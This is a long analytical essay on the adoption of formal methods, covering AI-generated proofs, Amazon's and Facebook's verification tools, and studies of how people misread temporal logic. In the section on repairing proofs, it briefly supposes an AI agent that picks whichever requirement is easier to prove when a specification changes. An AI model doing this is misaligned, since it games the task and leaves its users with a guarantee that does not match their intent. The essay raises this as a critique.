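The first two matter most to ordinary users, and other researchers have already started on the first. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project that two security groups began in mid-September. By the end of October, they had a proof about a complete x86 program. The move to x86 makes even simple operations complicated. The standard C library on their machine uses 316 instructions with 45 jumps to compare two strings, while the library in the RISC-V study uses 14 instructions with four jumps. Their program still has one thread and no shared libraries, and the proof assumes one particular processor.

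Trying to prove that the libraries never crash also revealed ways to crash them, because a proof cannot be completed where the theorem is false. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML. The figure of 239 counts only successes, since Claude did not manage to prove every target it tried. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the targets Claude could not prove.

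The study is good evidence that AI can take over the work of proving, but weak evidence about who can direct it, because its co-authors include Jason Gross and Nickolai Zeldovich, who had built verified software long before language models could help. Leip likewise describes combining frontier models with expert human guidance. In both cases, specialists used AI to do work that would otherwise have needed far more of them.

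### How little "does not crash" asks of an engineer

The property in the study, that a library should not crash, needs almost no human input to specify. Everyone agrees on it, and the same wording applies to an XML parser, an image decoder and a font reader. The researchers could therefore generate specifications automatically from the fuzz tests, without asking each library's maintainers what their code was for.

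A program can satisfy this specification and still do the wrong thing. When two copies of the payment service run at once and overspend the limit, both exit normally. A single-threaded service that mistakenly compares each request, instead of the total, with the limit also exits normally, and a no-crash proof would succeed for it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

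But fuzz tests can include richer requirements. The theorem also rules out failed assertions, so an engineer could add the line `assert(total <= limit)` to a test program and ask for a proof that it holds for every input. The engineer can write this in ordinary code, without learning Dafny or temporal logic. If the approach spreads, it may make specifications easier to express as well as proofs easier to produce. The engineer still has to think of the assertion, and the published results do not show how often the tests included assertions about what the library was meant to do.

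Several projects from 2026 went beyond crashes, but their specifications also came from something that already existed:

| Subject | What the AI-written proofs cover | Source of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | Fuzz tests |
| The Linux kernel's zlib compression code | The code follows its standard | A published internet standard |
| A new interpreter for part of Python | It behaves like CPython, the usual interpreter | CPython's behaviour |
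| A Rocq textbook | The Lean translation matches the original | The Rocq source code |
| CPython itself | Properties of Lean copies of its functions | CPython's source code |

OpenNET describes the second and third, which were part of the work with Theorem. The researchers compared the new interpreter's results with CPython's on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. Since a proof already showed that the interpreter followed its formal specification, the comparison largely tested the specification.

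Theorem's *lf-lean* explains that in the textbook project, a program read the Rocq source and generated the theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. This scales well because a larger source produces a larger specification. It works whenever the goal is to change old software's language or speed while preserving what it does, as in a great deal of programming. But someone has to decide what the old software should have done, because a faithful Lean translation of the faulty payment service would also overspend.

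The last project, *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), shows how far AI can get without a written specification. Python's reference manual barely covers unusual cases, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. The researchers had a Claude model copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about it. A second agent had to approve each function before it counted. By November the agents had covered 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them on ways ordinary Python code could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

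Ordinary engineers did not have to write down a new requirement in any of these projects. The projects greatly weaken the claim that proofs take too much work to attempt, but they barely affect the missing-specification view. An AI developer who wants a rule about what an agent may buy cannot take it from an existing fuzz test, internet standard or older program.

Kleppmann predicted that the challenge would move to defining the specification, but he argued that writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He also argued that AI could help by translating between formal and natural language, and he considered the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable. The risk is plausibly manageable for the spending limit, which an engineer can check by reading one line. For longer specifications, whether it is manageable depends on how well people can judge formal statements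 they did not write.

### Which problems of scale AI eases

Donaldson had blamed the limited impact of formal methods on the scale of proofs, algorithms, tools and teams, and he reconsidered all four in 2026. He thinks AI helps most with proofs, because it can keep suggesting candidate proofs for a checker to accept or reject. Researchers now routinely use Lean or Rocq to formalise results that only a few specialist groups would have attempted some years ago.

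He is less sure about algorithms, because a clever language model "cannot make the state space of a system smaller". If a model checker has to explore more states than its computer can handle, an AI user has the same problem as a human user. AI can help with smaller problems. For example, an agent could notice that a solver-based proof has stopped passing after an update, then adjust the solver's settings, the invariants and the hints about which facts to use until the proof passes again. This would spare people the work that Dafny users found soul-crushing, although the proofs would remain just as unstable.

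One could object that AI is good at finding proofs even though that problem is also intractable in general. Donaldson answers that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a worst-case search problem. People usually have a reason to believe that their program is correct, and a prover can follow that reason, whereas a model checker that has to visit every state can't use it.

Tools should become cheaper because AI can extend a verifier to support a company's unusual language features or connect it to a build system. Donaldson thinks researchers now have much less excuse for demonstrating methods only on toy languages. He is confident about using AI for prototypes, but not yet sure it will transform how lasting, high-quality software is built.

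AI reduces the expertise that team members need to do useful work. Donaldson found it enormously helpful for learning Lean, but he suspects that asking an AI at every obstacle will harm long-term understanding, because people often learn by being lost for a while. He predicts fewer deep experts and many more people who know enough to be effective. This would help adoption, provided the remaining experts can maintain the checkers and models everyone else depends on. He also warns that the benefits require access to the best models and a lot of computing power.

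### Repairing proofs when software changes

AI could change proof maintenance even more than it changes the writing of the first proof. When a code change breaks a proof, an AI agent can read the error, edit the proof and rerun the checker until the proof passes. If the change was an optimisation, the theorem stays the same, so the checker can verify each attempt without human help. Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at this work, and argues that if they can keep proofs up to date with the code, teams could combine formal methods with the small, frequent changes of agile development.

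The Tweag contributor describes AI repairing proofs after code changes on an ordinary project. The Anthropic study offers similar evidence, since Claude patched buggy libraries as well as proving properties of them. Both cover short periods, however. The CPython project may provide a harder test, because its Lean copies will have to match each new release of Python.

Repairing a proof is more complicated when the requirement changes. If the payment service gets separate limits for travel and food, an agent can rewrite the invariants and prove the new version, but someone has to decide whether an unspent travel allowance may pay for lunch. If the agent simply chooses whichever rule is easier to prove, it has not usefully maintained the proof.

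The break-even inequality shows how much this could matter. The proof for the ordinary payment service never saved as much time as it took, because each release needed 2 days of proof maintenance and saved only 1.2 days. Suppose that 5 of the initial 20 days went on the specification, and that AI reduces the other 15 to 1 and the maintenance to half a day. Each release then saves a net 0.7 days, which makes up for the initial work by the ninth release. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, but they illustrate how the specification could become most of the initial work, here five of the six days.

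### Proofs that do not fit together

AI may also produce many proofs that nobody can combine. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that AI has made proofs abundant, but that they remain isolated because each framework has its own definitions. The C language alone has dozens of incompatible formal accounts.

In the Dafny version of the payment service, `total` is a natural number with no upper bound. If a C rewrite stores it in 32 bits, a large enough sum can wrap around to a small number and pass the check. A proof of the Dafny version and a proof that the C compiler is correct would both still hold, but together they would not show that the running service respects the limit. Someone would also have to prove that the C program behaves like the Dafny one, using definitions that both tools accept.

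Galois wants the field to agree on one extensible formal definition of each major language, covering the odd features that production software uses. It also wants compilers and translators that come with proofs and match the speed of today's tools. Finally, it wants common foundations so that a proof in one framework can support a proof in another. Galois thinks AI makes this feasible at a pace that was impossible before, and Theorem's translation from Rocq to Lean is a small example. Proving properties of binaries also avoids part of the problem, because programs in every language end up as machine code. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that one model of the machine can replace many models of languages, although people still have to trust that model and the model of Linux.

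Conflicting definitions are a good reason to think that tool design still matters. An AI agent can tolerate a confusing error message, but it cannot combine two proofs whose definitions conflict until a person or another AI reconciles them.

### Whether cheap proofs are spreading

Keles, who works on software testing and verification, thinks it is hard to deny that AI has made formal verification mainstream. He points to a surge of start-ups and to developers of leading coding tools now discussing what they can prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

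This is close to what the AI view predicts, since an engineer got practical value from formal methods without writing the proofs. But Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, note that such a run finds bugs without yet showing that the code is correct. Cherny also leads the development of an AI coding tool, so his experience is weak evidence about engineers elsewhere. Start-ups and public enthusiasm don't show how many teams keep proofs up to date.

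Better counts of adoption would help to separate the explanations for why it is low. AI is making proofs much easier to produce, but most engineers' requirements are as vague as before. If adoption rises quickly, either better usability or lower cost could explain it, because AI reduces difficulty and expense together. If it barely rises, missing specifications or a lack of interest in guarantees would become more likely explanations. Kleppmann suspected that the limiting factor would soon be culture, because engineers would have to realise that formal methods had become practical.

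## Whether engineers at Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook adopted tools that were made easier

Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook were trying to make formal methods easier long before AI could write proofs. If difficulty is the main obstacle to adoption, their easier tools should have brought in more engineers. The companies reduced the difficulty in four ways: hiding the solver inside a product, checking ordinary code where developers already worked, having engineers check designs instead of code, and leaving the hardest proofs to specialists.

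### Hiding the solver inside a product

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, control who can reach their data by writing policies, which are lists of rules that allow or deny requests. The rules interact in ways that are hard to follow, and a mistake can expose a company's files to anyone on the internet. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates policies into formulas and checks them with an SMT solver. Zelkova can establish, for example, whether a policy allows public access.

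Customers did not have to write the formulas, but they still had to know what to ask. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues report in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that only some advanced users asked Zelkova their own questions. These users had to decide which property mattered, express it in Zelkova's query language and interpret the answer. Amazon therefore replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?" The tool works out who has access, and the customer decides whether that is what they intended.

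The paper's example is a policy with three rules. The first allows requests from networks A and B, and the second allows requests from organisation 2. The third denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. A denial overrides any permission, so the policy has this effect:

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
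| Network B | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

The tool cannot check every possible request with the solver because there are too many. It collects the values that the policy mentions and treats everything else as "any other", which leaves nine groups. It then looks for broad statements that describe who gets in. It starts with "everyone has access" and splits a statement whenever narrower ones would cover every request that the policy allows. It keeps "Network A has access" because the policy admits requests from A by organisations it never names, and no narrower statement covers those. It splits "Network B has access" because the policy admits only organisation 1 from there. The customer gets three statements: network A has access, organisation 2 has access, and organisation 1 has access from network B.

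The statement about organisation 2 is slightly too broad, since the policy denies organisation 2 access from network B. The tool allows such errors to keep the list short. The list never leaves out anyone who has access, so a customer who approves all three statements can trust the policy.

Amazon launched the tool as IAM Access Analyzer in December 2019. It reruns whenever a policy changes, and customers can turn it on with one click. Usage of Zelkova grew from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years. *Block Public Access* (2020) describes a related feature of S3, Amazon's storage service, that analyses millions of policies a day and can usually evaluate them from their structure without calling the solver.

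These figures count policies and solver calls, not people who decided to use formal methods. Many customers probably don't know that a solver is involved. Amazon made formal assurance very easy to use, but only by supplying the specification for customers, so the growth is weak evidence that they would write their own.

The work was still difficult, but Amazon's specialists took it over. If the solver runs out of time on a policy, Amazon has to treat the data as public, which can lock out its rightful users. When the specialists tested a newer version of one solver, it timed out on some policies that the old version could handle, so they ran both. The guarantee is also limited because Zelkova analyses policies individually. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* that AWS combines several types of policy that can interact, and they built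 another tool to analyse them together.

Microsoft had taken a similar approach with Static Driver Verifier, which grew out of a research project that began around 2000. A device driver has to follow rules about how it uses Windows, such as not acquiring a lock that it already holds. Microsoft wrote the rules and shipped them with the tool, so driver developers only had to supply their code. The tool reduces the driver to a program that keeps only the facts relevant to a rule, then explores that program's states. If it finds a violation that could not happen in the real driver, it adds detail and tries again.

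Donaldson counts Static Driver Verifier, like seL4 and CompCert, among the field's "islands of success". It succeeded partly because all Windows drivers use the same interface, so Microsoft could write one set of rules for all of them. In terms of the break-even inequality, Microsoft incurred *S* once and spread it over every driver. The developer of a payment service has no comparable set of rules to reuse.

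### Checking ordinary code where developers already work

Facebook's Infer is a static analysis tool, meaning it looks for errors in a program without running it. It came from academic research on program proofs, through a start-up that Facebook bought in 2013. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues explain in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) that Infer works out an approximate precondition and postcondition for each function and uses these when it analyses the function's callers. Dafny users have to write such conditions themselves.

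This lets Infer find errors that span many functions. In OpenSSL, a widely used security library, it found that a function could return a null pointer (a reference to nothing) and that the calling code used the result without checking for null. The null value came from several calls further down, and Infer's explanation of the bug had 61 steps. OpenSSL's developers fixed this and the other 14 bugs the team reported.

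The first attempt to get Facebook's engineers to use Infer failed. The Infer team ran it every night on the whole Android codebase, picked out 20 to 30 issues, and assigned each one to the developer who seemed best placed to fix it. The team had worked to get false alarms below an estimated 20%, but developers fixed almost none of the issues. The team then had Infer comment on new code during code review, alongside human reviewers. The fix rate rose to over 70%, though the analysis and the rate of false alarms hadn't changed.

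One explanation from Facebook's developers was that a report about old code interrupts their current work, whereas at code review they already have the code in mind. Another was that a nightly report may go to someone who has never worked on the code, while a comment on a new change almost always reaches the person who wrote it. Infer also has to comment quickly to reach developers while they have the code in mind. It aims to do so within 15 to 20 minutes, since a full analysis of an app can take over an hour and the review may be over by then.

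This is the best comparison in the industrial record, because the analysis stayed the same while the presentation of its results changed. But the bugs reported also differed. The nightly run reported problems in code already in use, and developers may have reasoned that a bug nobody had noticed could wait. Comments at code review covered only problems that the new change introduced. Part of the rise may therefore be due to which bugs Infer reported, not only when it reported them.

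Facebook switched Infer on for its engineers, so they also did not choose to adopt it. The fix rate shows that people act on warnings that fit into their work, but not whether they would learn to write specifications or proofs, which Infer does not require.

Infer also proves less than its academic origins might suggest. In 2016 the team began work on RacerD, an analysis meant to prove programs free of data races. After ten months, engineers on Facebook's Android app asked for help because they were about to convert hundreds of single-threaded classes to run in several threads. They could not wait another year for a finished proof tool, so the team gave up on proving that no races existed and released a fast analysis that found many of them. The team did prove that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races. Engineers can therefore take its warnings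 seriously, but the absence of warnings doesn't guarantee that a program is free of races.

Even a complete proof that no data races exist would not rule out the double payment. Suppose the payment service takes a lock to read the total, releases it, and takes it again to record the payment. No two threads ever touch the total at once, so there is no data race, but two requests can both pass the check before either is paid.

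By 2019 developers had fixed more than 100,000 issues that Infer reported. Facebook's second tool, Zoncolan, looks for security flaws in the company's server code and can analyse over 100 million lines in less than half an hour. It found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook recorded, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers. Security engineers handle some of Zoncolan's reports, so its audience is more specialised than Infer's. Distefano and colleagues also accept more false alarms from Zoncolan because a missed security flaw can do serious damage.

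Amazon has gone further in proving properties of ordinary code, using CBMC, a model checker for C. To check the payment service, an engineer would write a short program that resembles a unit test but with arbitrary requests instead of fixed ones. CBMC unrolls the loop up to a set number of passes, such as four, and uses a solver to check whether any list of up to four requests can take the total over the limit. The engineer doesn't need a loop invariant, because CBMC checks only a limited number of passes. If the check fails, CBMC gives the engineer values that cause the failure. The result covers longer lists only if CBMC can also show that they never occur.

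Amazon has used this method to check that its data centres' boot code and an operating system for small connected devices do not misuse memory. Kani, which builds on CBMC, does similar checks on Rust code. Brooker and Desai (2025) report in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* that the team behind Firecracker, Amazon's software for running virtual machines, used Kani on the boundary between a customer's virtual machine and its host. The proofs cover whatever the customer's machine tries to do, much as a proof about the payment service covers whatever an AI agent requests.

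Another Amazon team put ease of use ahead of proof when checking ShardStore, the software that stores data on individual machines in S3. According to Bornholt, in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-value Storage Node*, the team emphasised automation, usability and the ability to keep checking as the code changed, rather than full verification. The team wrote simple executable models of what the storage software should do, then used tools to look for differences between the models and the real code. Much of this was testing on generated inputs, with simulated crashes and hardware failures.

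The checks stopped 16 issues from reaching production, and engineers with no expertise in formal methods later extended them to new features. This supports the usability view unusually directly, because those engineers wrote specifications, which Infer's users did not. They probably find a model written as a program easier than a formula. But testing against a model gives weaker assurance than a proof, so the team made specifications usable partly by giving up proof.

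### Checking designs instead of code

Amazon's engineers started using TLA+ in 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that seven teams were using it and that engineers had applied it to ten large systems. Engineers at every level learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their own time and without help.

Amazon's first big success with TLA+ was on DynamoDB, a database it launched in January 2012. The engineer who designed the database's system for copying data had tested it extensively and written informal proofs that it was correct. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, the model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. The shortest version had 35 steps, which helps explain why reviews and tests had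 missed it.

Another engineer began with a bug his team already knew about, which had taken months of testing to appear. After two weeks of learning TLA+ and writing the specification, he ran the model checker, which found the bug in seconds. He then added the fix his team had designed and reviewed, and the checker found another way for the same problem to occur.

Advocates of TLA+ at Amazon called their introductory talk "Debugging Designs" and described the method as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". At first they avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", because engineers associated them with impractical research. Many beginners started with PlusCal, a notation that looks more like ordinary programming and translates into TLA+ automatically.

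In 2025, Brooker and Desai wrote that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once Amazon expanded its use beyond the first teams. Brooker was one of the engineers in the 2015 account who had taught themselves TLA+. Both accounts can be right if the first users were unusually keen or unusually good at it. Two to three weeks would then be a fair estimate for volunteers with a difficult design problem, but too optimistic for engineers in general.

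Brooker and Desai blame the fact that TLA+ looks more like mathematics than programming. Amazon responded with P, a language it has developed since 2019. In TLA+, an engineer would describe a payment as a formula relating the total before a step to the total after it. In P, the engineer would write the agent and the payment service as two machines that send each other messages, and program what each does when a message arrives. Amazon's engineers already build their systems from services that communicate this way. The checker then tries different orderings of the messages, one of which would lead to the double payment.

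Teams working on many of Amazon's main products, including S3, DynamoDB and the EC2 computing service, have used P. The S3 team used it to redesign part of the service so that anyone who reads a file right after a change gets the new version. With P, the team found several mistakes in the design before building it.

P also helps with a weakness that engineers immediately noticed in TLA+. Newcombe and colleagues write that they were most often asked how anyone knows that the code matches the verified design, and that the answer is "we do not know". In 2023 Amazon built PObserve, which checks the logs of a running system for events that the P specification doesn't allow. This gets more use out of a specification the team has already written, though it doesn't prove that the code is correct.

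The move to P is close to what the usability view predicts. Amazon saw its engineers struggle with TLA+, gave them a more familiar language, and many teams used it. But Brooker and Desai do not say how many engineers used TLA+ before the change or P after it, and Desai helped to create P. Engineers also continued to use TLA+ alongside P, for example to model a new protocol for committing transactions in Amazon's Aurora database. Brooker and Desai list a steep learning curve, the need for specialised expertise and unfriendly tools as the main barriers to adoption, even with P available.

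Microsoft engineers working on Cosmos DB, a database in the company's Azure cloud, also used TLA+ to specify the database's guarantees about when customers will see each other's changes. This shows that TLA+ is useful outside Amazon, but not how many of Microsoft's engineers could learn it.

In a smaller study, *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners from companies that use Dezyne, including ASML, Philips and Thermo Fisher. Dezyne is a commercial tool designed to avoid many of these difficulties. Verum, a Dutch company, sells it to makers of machines and medical equipment. Developers use a language that looks like ordinary programming to describe how a system's components communicate. Dezyne checks for standard faults, such as two components waiting for each other forever, and shows the steps that lead to any fault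 it finds. It then generates the C or C++ code, so developers don't have to wonder whether the code matches the design.

Chiari and colleagues describe Dezyne's learning curve as arguably quite flat for experienced programmers, but all seven users told them it was hard to use and especially hard to learn. They still kept using it, and all seven thought formal methods helped them get products to market faster. Four were happy with how well Dezyne handled large systems. When a component was too big to verify, users split it into smaller ones.

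Five of the seven also believed that people can assess the quality of complex systems without formal methods, compared with only 42% of the formal methods experts in an earlier survey. These users seem to consider Dezyne worthwhile but not necessary, which is closer to the cost view. One of them said the main problem was knowing whether they were modelling the right thing, which no change to the language would solve.

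The sample is very weak evidence about engineers in general. Verum's managers referred the participants, one of the paper's authors works for Verum, and the sample included no companies that had tried Dezyne and dropped it. Complaints about difficulty are more credible because they come from people the vendor chose.

### Leaving the proofs to specialists

AWS has an authorization engine that checks each request against the policies Zelkova analyses and allows or denies it. The engine does this more than a billion times a second. By 2019 Amazon's engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change to the engine was safe. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how Amazon spent four years replacing it with a version proved correct in Dafny.

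Amazon's engineers first considered verifying the existing Java code of their authorization engine, but the tools for Java could not deal with how it handled errors and changing data. So they rewrote the engine in Dafny and compiled it back to Java. Facebook had found bugs by adding a tool for the language its engineers already used, but that approach was not enough for Amazon to fully prove what its code does.

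Dafny's standard compiler produces Java that is slow and hard to read, so the team wrote another one whose output looks like code written by a person. The engineers who ran the old engine could then review the new one without knowing Dafny, which Chakarov and colleagues consider crucial to winning their trust. The compiler took about a third of the effort. Specification, proofs and implementation took another third, and testing took the rest.

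The finished engine has about 2,750 lines of Dafny implementation and roughly five times as much specification and proof. Proof instability became a serious problem as the project grew. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, and the repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days.

The team moved verification to a standard set of cloud machines, which removed differences between engineers' computers and cut the time for a full check from 30 minutes to under 10. It also ran each proof several times with different random settings and measured how much the solver's effort varied, because large variation is a sign that a proof may soon fail. Engineers saw these measurements whenever they reviewed a change, and the system blocked changes that made the proofs much less stable.

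Finally, they rewrote the worst proofs so that the solver had less to work out. This lengthened the proofs for the part of the engine that handles text from 300 lines to 1,100. The number of fragile steps in the whole project fell from 41 to 4. Experienced Dafny users elsewhere had also given up automation to make their proofs last.

The team also had to check its specification against the old engine, whose behaviour it was meant to reproduce. Early tests exposed 13 differences. The team then ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests and found seven more. In one case, the specification ignored milliseconds, which the team had thought nobody needed, and this occasionally changed a decision. All seven came from mistakes in the specification, not the proofs or the tools. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ real requests.

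Amazon switched to the new engine in early 2024 without incident, and decisions became about three times faster. The team could make aggressive optimisations because it could prove that they did not change the engine's behaviour.

This is an impressive success for formal methods but weak support for the usability view. The paper has 38 authors, including Rustan Leino, who created Dafny. Amazon accepted long delays and wrote its own compiler because a mistake in this engine could affect every customer. Few other projects could justify that, and the evidence from the rest of Amazon is less encouraging. Donaldson cites a 2022 Amazon talk in which instability was one of the obstacles to Dafny's adoption there. According to a 2025 post on Dafny's own blog, the annotations also require a knowledge of logic that most developers don't have.

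The team behind Cedar, a newer Amazon policy language made public in 2023, changed tools because of proof instability. They first wrote the specification and proofs in Dafny, which they chose for its balance of usability and automation, and later moved to Lean, where proofs take more detail but are more stable. A study of beginners would probably have ranked Dafny higher because it was easier to start with, but Lean was easier for this team to use over time.

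The Cedar team made one part of the job easier by proving properties of the Lean specification instead of the production code. It writes that code separately in Rust and compares the two on large numbers of random inputs. This gives less assurance than a proof about the code itself, as Chakarov and colleagues point out, but it lets the engineers who write the Rust work as usual.

Researchers at Microsoft and several universities wrote EverCrypt, a library of verified cryptography, in a restricted form of F*, which a compiler translates into readable C. Firefox and the Linux kernel both include code from the library. Their developers can call this code like any other C library, without knowing F*.

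Amazon did something similar with RSA, a common encryption method. Specialists used the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that a faster version for Amazon's own processors was correct. The new version increased throughput by up to 94%, so the proof helped Amazon save money as well as avoid mistakes. Cryptography is well suited to this arrangement because published standards define what the code must do, the code rarely changes, and a great many programs can share it.

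### Easier tools, weaker guarantees

Most of the tools that ordinary engineers took up ask them to write very little, and most of them guarantee less in return:

| Tool | What its users have to write | What can still go wrong after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Access Analyzer | Only the policy | Several types of policy interact |
| Static Driver Verifier | Only the driver | The driver has a fault that Microsoft's rules don't cover |
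| Infer | Only the program | The analysis misses a bug |
| CBMC and Kani | A test-like program and the conditions to check | The failure needs more steps than the check allowed |
| TLA+ and P | A model of the design and its requirements | The code differs from the design |
| Dafny, in the authorization engine | Code, specification and proof | The specification or the compiler is wrong |

Infer became popular by removing most of the tasks that make Dafny hard, but it also gave up the guarantee of a full proof. We therefore can't use Facebook's high fix rate to estimate how many engineers would use Dafny if someone improved its error messages. Verified cryptography is the main exception to this tradeoff, because developers who use it get the benefit of a full proof without writing any of it. But they can only reuse properties that someone else has already specified and proved.

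The accounts also come almost entirely from people who built or promoted the tools, and companies rarely publish articles about teams that tried a method and gave up. None of the studies randomly assigned teams to an easier or a harder tool, and only Facebook compared two ways of offering the same tool. Amazon could run a more informative test by teaching P to some new teams and TLA+ to others, then counting how many in each group still maintained a specification a year later.

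Without such a test, it is hard to separate the effect of easier tools from that of management support, which many of these projects had. At Amazon, the order of events suggests that support and need mattered a great deal. Newcombe tried to persuade colleagues to use TLA+ before the success with DynamoDB, but found that engineers had almost no spare time for it "unless compelled by need". After that success, managers recommended TLA+ to other teams, and by 2015 they were setting aside engineers' time for it in their annual plans, although it had become no easier to learn.

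## Whether training closes the gap

When Amazon's managers set aside time for engineers to learn TLA+, they assumed that training could make up for a difficult tool. Many people in American aerospace seem to agree, since education was the category of barrier with the most answers in the Air Force survey. Amazon's first TLA+ users reported useful results within two to three weeks. But people can learn to run a model checker without learning to write a correct specification, and the checker will test whatever formula they give it.

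Researchers at Brown University and their collaborators have studied this problem in detail for linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL treats the behaviour of a system as an endless sequence of states and adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `always(p)` | *p* holds now and in every later state |
| `eventually(p)` | *p* holds now or in some later state |
| `next_state(p)` | *p* holds in the next state |
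| `p until q` | *q* holds at some point, and *p* holds in every state before that |

### What people get wrong about temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) began to doubt that LTL's small set of operators makes it easy to learn after two of them attended a research talk about robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

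They then ran four rounds of tests over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, which exposed confusions that an expert might not think to test for. The researchers gave the most revealing questions to 57 students the following year, then to 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, and finally to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants had to decide whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula, explain a formula in English, and write a formula for an English sentence. The error rates for the two translation tasks were:

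| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Participants did worst at writing formulas, which engineers have to do to specify a system. The 57 students had already attended four lectures and completed a lab and two assignments, but they answered without a tool that could show them examples of what their formulas allowed.

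Donaldson recalls Hall's old argument that formal methods don't require highly trained mathematicians, because the mathematics of specification is easy. Donaldson thinks writing specifications is harder than Hall claimed. These results support Donaldson, at least for temporal logic, since people who used it in their research got more than a quarter of very short formulas wrong.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out `always`. Without it, `total <= limit` constrains only the first state, so a payment service that starts within the limit and overspends on its first payment would satisfy the formula. The engineer has to write `always(total <= limit)`.

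The operator `until` caused a different problem. Suppose an engineer writes `blocked until approved` to keep payments blocked until the user approves them. This formula also requires the user to approve at some point, so if the user never does, a service that correctly blocks payments forever violates it. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud misunderstood this requirement.

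### A formula that allows a double charge

One question asked for a formula stating that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. An engineer would face the same problem in specifying that a service charges a customer exactly once. The typical wrong answer, with a charge in place of the light, is:

```
eventually(charge and next_state(always(not charge)))
```

Read from left to right, this looks correct: at some point there is a charge, and from then on there are no more. But `eventually` doesn't pick out the first charge. Any charge will do, so if the service charges the customer five times and then stops, the fifth charge satisfies the formula. A correct version also has to rule out earlier charges:

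```
(not charge) until (charge and next_state(always(not charge)))
```

The two formulas agree on most simple cases, which makes the mistake hard to notice:

| What the service does | Correct formula | Common wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Never charges | Violated | Violated |
| Waits, charges once and stops | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Charges, waits, charges again and stops | Violated | Satisfied |
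| Keeps charging forever | Violated | Violated |

A model checker using the wrong formula would report no error in a service that charges people twice. Four of the researchers' answers contained this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included a group closer to AI developers. The group was 24 people tested through a symposium on temporal logic in AI, 17 of whom named AI as a main research area. Of the formulas they wrote, 34% were wrong. Each person saw a random selection of questions, so only about ten would have had to write a formula for "exactly once", and four of them made the mistake above. They may have rushed, because the organisers had allotted 15 minutes. Even so, experience with the notation doesn't prevent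 these errors.

### How much a lecture teaches

The later study also tested students before and after a lecture, in an embedded systems course at an American university where the instructor could spend little time on LTL. Thirty-one students took a short test after reading the textbook, and 24 took a longer one after the lecture. The error rate for writing formulas barely changed, from 66% to 63%, while the rate for explaining formulas fell from 48% to 39%.

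The second test was harder, so this result doesn't show that the lecture failed. One question that appeared in both tests gives a fairer comparison. It asked for a formula stating that the red light cannot stay on for three states in a row. In the first test, eight of the 31 students treated a chain of three `next_state` operators as covering every state along the way, when it refers only to the last one. In the second, three of the 24 made the same mistake. The numbers are small, but this confusion may be easy to correct, since the 2022 study found no sign of it among students who had received more teaching.

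Students at a British university did much better. They were final-year or master's students who had chosen a module on self-programming agents, which relies heavily on temporal logic. After one lecture on LTL, the 2023 class answered 92% of the questions correctly, while the embedded systems students, also after one lecture, answered 64% correctly on nearly the same test. People can therefore learn LTL well, but a lecture seems to help students much more when they have the right background and a reason to care. When the British students moved on to a version of LTL for finite sequences, they still got 21% of their formulas wrong in 2023 and 25% in 2024.

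Greenman and colleagues distinguish mistakes, which may be slips, from misconceptions, which are wrong beliefs about what an operator means. They cite education research suggesting that explaining the right answer is unlikely to remove a misconception, and that people learn more from activities that confront them with their own wrong belief.

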